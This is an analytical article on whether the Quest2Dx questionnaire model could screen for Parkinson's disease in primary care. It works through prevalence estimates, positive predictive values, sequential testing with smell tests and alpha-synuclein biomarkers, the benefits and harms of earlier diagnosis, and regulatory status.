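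A health-record model doesn't require patients to fill in a questionnaire, so a clinic could apply it to every patient at once. But it can use only what patients have told their doctors. Predicting PD two years ahead is also easier than predicting it a decade ahead, because some people will already have seen a doctor about a stiff shoulder or a shaking hand. A model that recognised those complaints could shorten the delay before diagnosis without detecting the prodromal stage.

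PPMI is collecting data that researchers could use to test many models. Levinson reports in *Data collection, screening expanded in Parkinson's disease study* that people without PD can now request a free smell test from age 40, down from 60. PPMI uses smell tests alongside a laboratory test for clumps of alpha-synuclein, and some people over 60 without a diagnosis have tested positive for the clumps. These people are especially useful to follow, but researchers cannot yet tell from the positive results how many will develop PD.

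Lowering the age to 40 gives researchers a chance to observe much earlier stages, but they have to wait longer. PPMI has also begun to share some individual results with participants, including those of the alpha-synuclein test. A positive result can change people's answers, as a diagnosis can, so researchers testing a questionnaire would do best to use the answers participants gave before they saw their results.

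The most ambitious project is a plan to screen people aged 40 and over across Thailand, described in *The rise of Parkinson’s disease is a global challenge* (Bhidayasiri, Sringean and colleagues, 2024). Participants answer 20 questions about PD symptoms and complete phone tasks that record eight measures of voice, tremor, finger movement, walking and balance. Machine learning combines the data to identify people who have early signs of PD or are at risk of it. The paper is a protocol that explains how the researchers chose and checked the questions and tasks, and it contains no screening results.

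Several of the phone tasks also appear in the CheckPD app. Win, with Bhidayasiri as a co-author, tested the app only on people whose diagnosis was already known.

The Thai programme aims to find people who already have undiagnosed PD and to predict who will develop it later, and these aims need different lengths of follow-up. Many people in Thailand may have PD that no doctor has recognised. Bhidayasiri and colleagues note that as many as 80% of Thai patients have never seen a specialist neurologist, and that patients at their Bangkok centre have typically had symptoms for three to five years before diagnosis. Within months, neurologists could measure how well the app finds undiagnosed people by examining everyone it flags and a random sample of those it clears. Checking its predictions for healthy 40-year-olds would take much longer, because the average age at diagnosis in Thailand is about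 63.

### Where Quest2Dx stands

Neither the 2024 conference abstract nor the abstract of *Language Modeling Screens Parkinson's Disease with Self-reported Questionnaires* describes a completed or planned test of Quest2Dx on people followed from before diagnosis. In *Quest2Dx*, the researchers wrote that classifying patients from self-reported data "shows the promise" of screening in primary care. That wording is fair, since nobody had yet tried the model there. RPI's summary of its 2026 announcement mentions no follow-up study either.

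The researchers may be able to use existing data. PPMI Online's records should include people who joined without a diagnosis and reported one later, because participants update their answers regularly. The researchers could run Quest2Dx on these people's earliest answers, just as the Bruneck researchers applied the 2015 criteria to information from 2005.

If 1 to 4 in every 1,000 people develop PD each year, about 37 to 147 of the 12,210 people without PD in the 2024 data would develop it within three years. The number could be lower if many of them are young, or higher if many joined because of symptoms or a family history. With 100 new cases, a sensitivity of 70% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

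The researchers would have to keep these people out of the training data, where their earliest questionnaires are labeled "no PD". They would also need to compare Quest2Dx with a model that uses only age and sex.

These studies should report results by the time between questionnaire and diagnosis. If scores rise only in the last few months before diagnosis, when a person may already be waiting to see a neurologist, Quest2Dx would save little time. If scores are already high three years before diagnosis, family doctors could refer some patients much earlier than they otherwise would.

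## What a positive result would mean in primary care

A patient who tests positive on Quest2Dx will want to know how likely they are to have PD. Calculating this probability, called the positive predictive value, requires an estimate of how many of the doctor's patients have undiagnosed PD.

### How common undiagnosed PD is

Researchers can count undiagnosed cases by screening a whole community. *Prevalence of parkinsonism and Parkinson's disease in Europe* (1997) combined five surveys from France, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, in which researchers screened 14,636 people aged 65 or older in person. After adjustment for age, 1.6% had PD, and 24% of the people with PD learned of it only through the survey. That is about 38 undiagnosed people per 10,000.

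In *Screening for undiagnosed parkinsonism in people aged 65 years and over* (2005), Taylor, Counsell and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 2,449 people and followed it with neurological examinations. Among the 1,556 who replied, they found four with undiagnosed parkinsonism, or 26 per 10,000. Because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 7 to 66 per 10,000.

The share of people with Parkinson's who are undiagnosed varies widely between places. *Prevalence of Advanced Parkinson's Disease in Patients Treated in the Hospitals* reports that screening found 53.3% of the patients in a door-to-door study in central Spain. In the United Kingdom, *New Parkinson's prevalence data reveals critical gaps in diagnosis*, from the charity Parkinson's UK, gives figures of 166,000 people diagnosed and 21,000 undiagnosed, which would make the undiagnosed share about 11%.

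Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 patients have undiagnosed Parkinson's disease. This figure slightly favours the model because it is a little above the European estimate.

### From the AUROC to a patient's chances

The abstract of *Language Modeling Screens Parkinson's Disease with Self-reported Questionnaires* gives AUROCs but no sensitivity or specificity. Readers can estimate both by assuming that the scores of people with and without PD follow bell curves of the same width.

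Let the average score of people with PD be d standard deviations above everyone else's. If one person comes from each group, the difference between their scores averages d and has a standard deviation of √2, because both scores vary. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(d ÷ √2). If z is the number for which Φ(z) equals the AUROC, then d = √2 × z. A threshold halfway between the two averages is d ÷ 2, or z ÷ √2, from each of them, so:

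sensitivity = specificity = Φ(z ÷ √2)

The AUROC of 0.977 on PPMI Online gives about 92%. The lower AUROC from the cross-questionnaire test, 0.920, gives about 84%.

If the model is right for 92% of people with PD and 92% of people without it, it flags 46 of the 50 people with PD. It also flags 8% of the other 9,950, or 796 people, so only 5.5% of those with a positive result have PD. At 84%, it flags 42 people with PD and 1,592 without, and the share drops to 2.6%. The 84% figure is the better guide for a clinic that uses its own form, and it may still be optimistic because the people in that test knew their diagnosis.

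A negative result is much more reliable than a positive one. If sensitivity and specificity are both 92%, 9,158 of 10,000 people would test negative, and 4 of them would have PD, or about 1 in 2,300. But the risk was only 1 in 200 before the test, so most patients would gain little reassurance.

A positive result would be correct far more often among the survey volunteers than in primary care. In the sample that *Quest2Dx* describes, 69% of respondents had PD, so with sensitivity and specificity both at 92%, about 96% of positive results would be correct. The table shows how the positive predictive value changes with the share of people who have the disease.

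| Share with PD among those tested | Sensitivity and specificity of 92% | Sensitivity and specificity of 84% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (assumed for primary care) | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 19% | 10% |
| 5% | 38% | 22% |
| 10% | 56% | 37% |
| 69% (PPMI Online sample) | 96% | 92% |

Age also has a large effect. In the European surveys, PD affected 0.6% of people aged 65 to 69 and 3.6% of those aged 80 to 84. If 24% of cases were undiagnosed at every age, the positive predictive value at 92% sensitivity and specificity would be about 1.6% in the younger group and 9% in the older one.

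The score itself also needs adjusting for primary care. If a score of 0.74 meant a 74% chance of PD among the PPMI Online volunteers, the odds would be 2.85 to 1, only 1.25 times the starting odds of 2.28 to 1 in that sample. In primary care, multiplying the starting odds of 50 to 9,950 by 1.25 gives a probability of about 0.6%. Even a score of 0.99 would mean a probability of only about 18%.

### A stricter threshold

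A clinic could replace the halfway threshold with one that cleared 99% of people without PD. With the same bell curves and an AUROC of 0.977, sensitivity would be about 69%. The model would then flag about 34 people with PD and 100 without, for a positive predictive value of about 26%. With an AUROC of 0.920, it would flag 18 people with PD and 100 without, for a positive predictive value of about 16%.

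The stricter threshold removes nearly 700 false alarms but misses 12 more people with PD, which may be worthwhile where neurologists are scarce. This estimate is less reliable, though, because it depends on the far end of the bell curve, where real scores often don't fit the curve.

Taylor and colleagues' results show the opposite trade-off. Two simple screening questions had a sensitivity of 95% for newly diagnosed parkinsonism but a specificity of only 28%. If they performed the same way for PD, they would flag about 7,200 of the 10,000 patients to find 47 or 48 people with the disease. Quest2Dx would be a large improvement on this even at 84%. More than a third of the people in that study never replied. If Quest2Dx had the same response rate, and people with PD were as likely to reply as others, it would find about 29 of the 50 people with PD instead of 46.

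### Testing only patients with symptoms

Doctors could instead offer the questionnaire only to patients who already have a suspicious symptom, but such symptoms are common. *Parkinsonism Risk Factors in Salt Lake City, Utah*, a community survey, found that about 20% of people reported a poor sense of smell and about 20% reported constipation.

Suppose a doctor tests only the 2,000 people with constipation, and that this group includes 25 of the 50 people with undiagnosed PD. At 92% sensitivity and specificity, the model flags 23 people with PD and 158 without, so the positive predictive value rises from 5.5% to about 13%. The other 25 people with PD are not tested.

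The actual gain may be smaller. A model that uses constipation as a clue will give higher scores to people who have it but not Parkinson's, so its specificity will be lower in this group than in the general population. If specificity fell to 85% and sensitivity stayed the same, false alarms would rise to 296 and the positive predictive value would be only 7%.

Selection works better when it uses rarer and more specific signs, or something the questionnaire doesn't measure, such as a doctor's observation that a patient no longer swings one arm. The Salt Lake City paper cites earlier research in which only 6.1% of people with no sense of smell and an abnormal brain ultrasound developed Parkinson's disease within three years. Among people with laboratory-confirmed REM sleep behaviour disorder and an abnormal brain scan or ultrasound, 30% developed parkinsonism within two and a half years.

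### What happens after a referral

A neurologist would start with a physical examination, which needs no equipment and can lead directly to a diagnosis. A normal examination doesn't rule out prodromal Parkinson's disease.

A smell test is cheap and painless, and patients can do some versions at home. It can't identify the cause of a poor result, which may be a viral infection, a sinus problem or smoking.

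For a dopamine transporter scan, staff inject a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine nerve endings, then scan the brain some hours later. The procedure exposes the patient to a small dose of radiation and costs far more than a smell test. It can help distinguish PD from essential tremor, which leaves these nerve endings intact. But multiple system atrophy and some other diseases destroy them too, and neurologist Pravin Khemani calls the scan "not very specific" in *New Parkinson's disease test can help refine treatments*, an interview published by the Seattle hospital group Swedish.

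Other tests look for abnormal alpha-synuclein. In a seed amplification assay, a laboratory adds normal alpha-synuclein to a patient's sample. Any misfolded alpha-synuclein in the sample acts as a seed, causing the normal protein to form fibres that a fluorescent dye makes visible. The best-studied version uses spinal fluid, which a doctor draws through a needle in the lower back. The procedure is safe for most people but can cause a severe headache.

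*Current Status of α-Synuclein Biomarkers and the Need for α-Synuclein PET Tracers* reports that the spinal-fluid test had a sensitivity of 87.7% for PD and a specificity of 96.3% among 1,123 participants in PPMI. *Seed Amplification Assays for Parkinson's Disease* (Kong, Satoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a sensitivity of 93.3% to 94.6% and a pooled specificity of 94%.

Skin is easier to sample. The doctor numbs three spots and removes a piece three millimetres wide from each, and a pathologist stains the samples to look for abnormal alpha-synuclein in the nerves. *Skin Biopsy Detection of Phosphorylated α-Synuclein in Patients With Synucleinopathies* (2024) reports a blinded study of this method at 30 sites. The test was positive in 89 of 96 people with PD and 4 of 120 people in the comparison group, according to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service. It was also positive in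 54 of 55 people with multiple system atrophy, so it can't distinguish the two diseases.

Results from skin samples depend heavily on the laboratory and the method. *Skin-Based α-Synuclein Deposits Detection Across the Prodromal Continuum of Synucleinopathies* cites a direct comparison in which staining was 97% accurate and seed amplification 82%. By contrast, *Alpha-synuclein seeding amplification assays in Lewy body dementia* describes a study in which seed amplification was positive in 87.2% of people with PD and staining in only 40.7%, but seed amplification was also positive in 13% of the comparison group.

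Blood and saliva would be easier still to collect. *A minimally Invasive Biomarker for Sensitive and Accurate Diagnosis of Parkinson’s Disease* (Wang, Gilliland and colleagues, 2024) found that seed amplification on both samples together had a sensitivity and specificity of about 96%. Only 74 people gave both samples, and the specificity reflects one false positive among the 26 who were healthy. The study excluded patients with other forms of parkinsonism.

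Doctors in the United States can already order a commercial skin test, Syn-One. According to the Parkinson's Foundation's *A Skin Test Could Detect Parkinson’s and Related Diseases*, the manufacturer says Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, typically covers 80% of the fee. The foundation adds that nobody knows whether some people have the abnormal protein the test detects but never develop symptoms. This uncertainty matters more in screening than in a specialist clinic, where most patients who take the test already have symptoms.

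### Adding tests in sequence

Giving a skin biopsy to all 842 people with a positive questionnaire would require 2,526 skin samples to find about 43 people with PD. A cheaper test between the questionnaire and the biopsy would spare most of the 842 from needing a biopsy.

If this middle test has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and its errors are independent of the questionnaire's, 37 of the 46 people with PD and 159 of the 796 without it would test positive. That would raise the positive predictive value from 5.5% to about 19%. The next row of the table applies the skin-staining results from the 30-site study to the people who test positive.

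| Step | People tested | Flagged with PD | Flagged without PD | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 10,000 | 46 | 796 | 5.5% |
| Test with 80% sensitivity and specificity | 842 | 37 | 159 | 19% |
| Skin biopsy | 196 | 34 | 5 | 87% |

Each step also misses some people with the disease, for a total of 16 of the 50. If the skin test instead performed as seed amplification did in the study with 13% false positives, the final positive predictive value would be about 61%.

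The weakest assumption is that the two tests' errors are independent. If the questionnaire asks about smell and the middle step is a smell test, many of the people the questionnaire wrongly flags will have a poor sense of smell for some reason other than PD. If the smell test then wrongly flagged 40% of these false positives instead of 20%, the positive predictive value after two steps would be about 10%, not 19%. The two-step results for PREDIGT don't show what would happen in primary care, because more than half of the people Li and colleagues tested had PD.

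The skin-test figures may not hold in primary care either. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, notes that the comparison group in the 30-site study was younger than the patients and that the researchers did not confirm the diagnoses by autopsy. Some people in the comparison group who tested positive may have had early disease, in which case the test's specificity is higher than measured.

The same could be true of some of Quest2Dx's false alarms. If 150 of the 9,950 people without diagnosable PD were in the prodromal stage and the model flagged half of them, counting those 75 flags as correct would raise the questionnaire's positive predictive value from 5.5% to about 13%.

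### Benefits and harms of finding PD earlier

People who already have movement signs that no doctor has recognised would benefit most. Levodopa could ease their slowness and stiffness now, and a diagnosis would explain symptoms they may have attributed to age. The University of Vermont also links earlier treatment with better health outcomes, but it was announcing a tool for specialists, who see patients much later than a screening programme would.

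A person in the prodromal stage has less to gain. Doctors can treat constipation, depression or poor sleep without knowing that PD is the cause, and levodopa does little for someone who moves normally. As of late 2026, no treatment has been proven to slow the disease. In NewYork-Presbyterian's *New Study Shows Promise of Test to Detect Parkinson’s Disease Early*, neurologist Miran Salgado says the aim of early detection is to develop treatments that can stop or slow PD. Such treatments would benefit future patients more than people screened today.

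Still, some people would want to know. They could plan their work and finances, make their bedroom safer if they act out dreams, or join a drug trial. Researchers already use skin tests to select trial participants, according to Khemani, and a questionnaire could help them decide whom to invite. At the rate in the table, finding 500 people with undiagnosed PD would take about 147,000 completed questionnaires, which is a lot for a clinic but feasible for an online study.

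False alarms are the main drawback. For every person with PD whom the questionnaire flags at 92%, it flags 17 people without PD. A neurologist can tell them that they have no movement signs, but can't promise that they won't develop PD, so some will worry for years. A clinic could reduce this harm by sending the questionnaire and a smell card together and giving patients only the combined result.

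Specialists' time may be an even tighter limit. New diagnoses in the United Kingdom fell from 26,000 in 2019 to 19,300 in 2021 and have not fully recovered, according to Parkinson's UK's *Parkinson's prevalence in the UK*. The charity blames a shortage of specialists and long waiting lists, and says that more than 20,000 people are waiting for a diagnosis. Screening a million people at 92% accuracy would produce about 84,000 referrals, more than three times the number diagnosed in 2019. About 4,600 of those referred would have PD, and the other referrals could delay care for patients whose doctors already suspect it.

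The case for screening everyone over a certain age is therefore currently weak. It is easier to defend offering Quest2Dx to patients whose doctors already have some reason for concern, with a smell test before any referral. If a drug that slows PD becomes available, missing a case will do much more harm, and more false alarms may be worth accepting.

### Regulatory status

There is no public sign that Quest2Dx has regulatory clearance. Targeted News Service's summary of RPI's announcement and the abstracts of the 2024 papers mention no application to a regulator.

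In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration generally treats software that helps diagnose a disease as a medical device. The law exempts some software for health professionals if they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. Quest2Dx might not qualify, because a doctor can't easily trace how its transformer model produced a score from 131 answers.

A test can reach patients without FDA approval. The Hospitalist reported that, as of 2024, the FDA had not approved Syn-One as a diagnostic test for Parkinson's disease, but laboratories could offer it to detect abnormal alpha-synuclein and bill Medicare for it. A test's availability is therefore weak evidence that it works for screening.

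Win lists calibration and an evaluation of the clinical workflow among the studies the CheckPD phone app still needs before clinical use, and Quest2Dx needs both too. A calibration study would check whether about 5 in 100 patients whom the model gives a 5% risk have PD. A workflow study would measure how many patients finish the form, how often doctors act on the result, and how long referred patients wait to see a neurologist.
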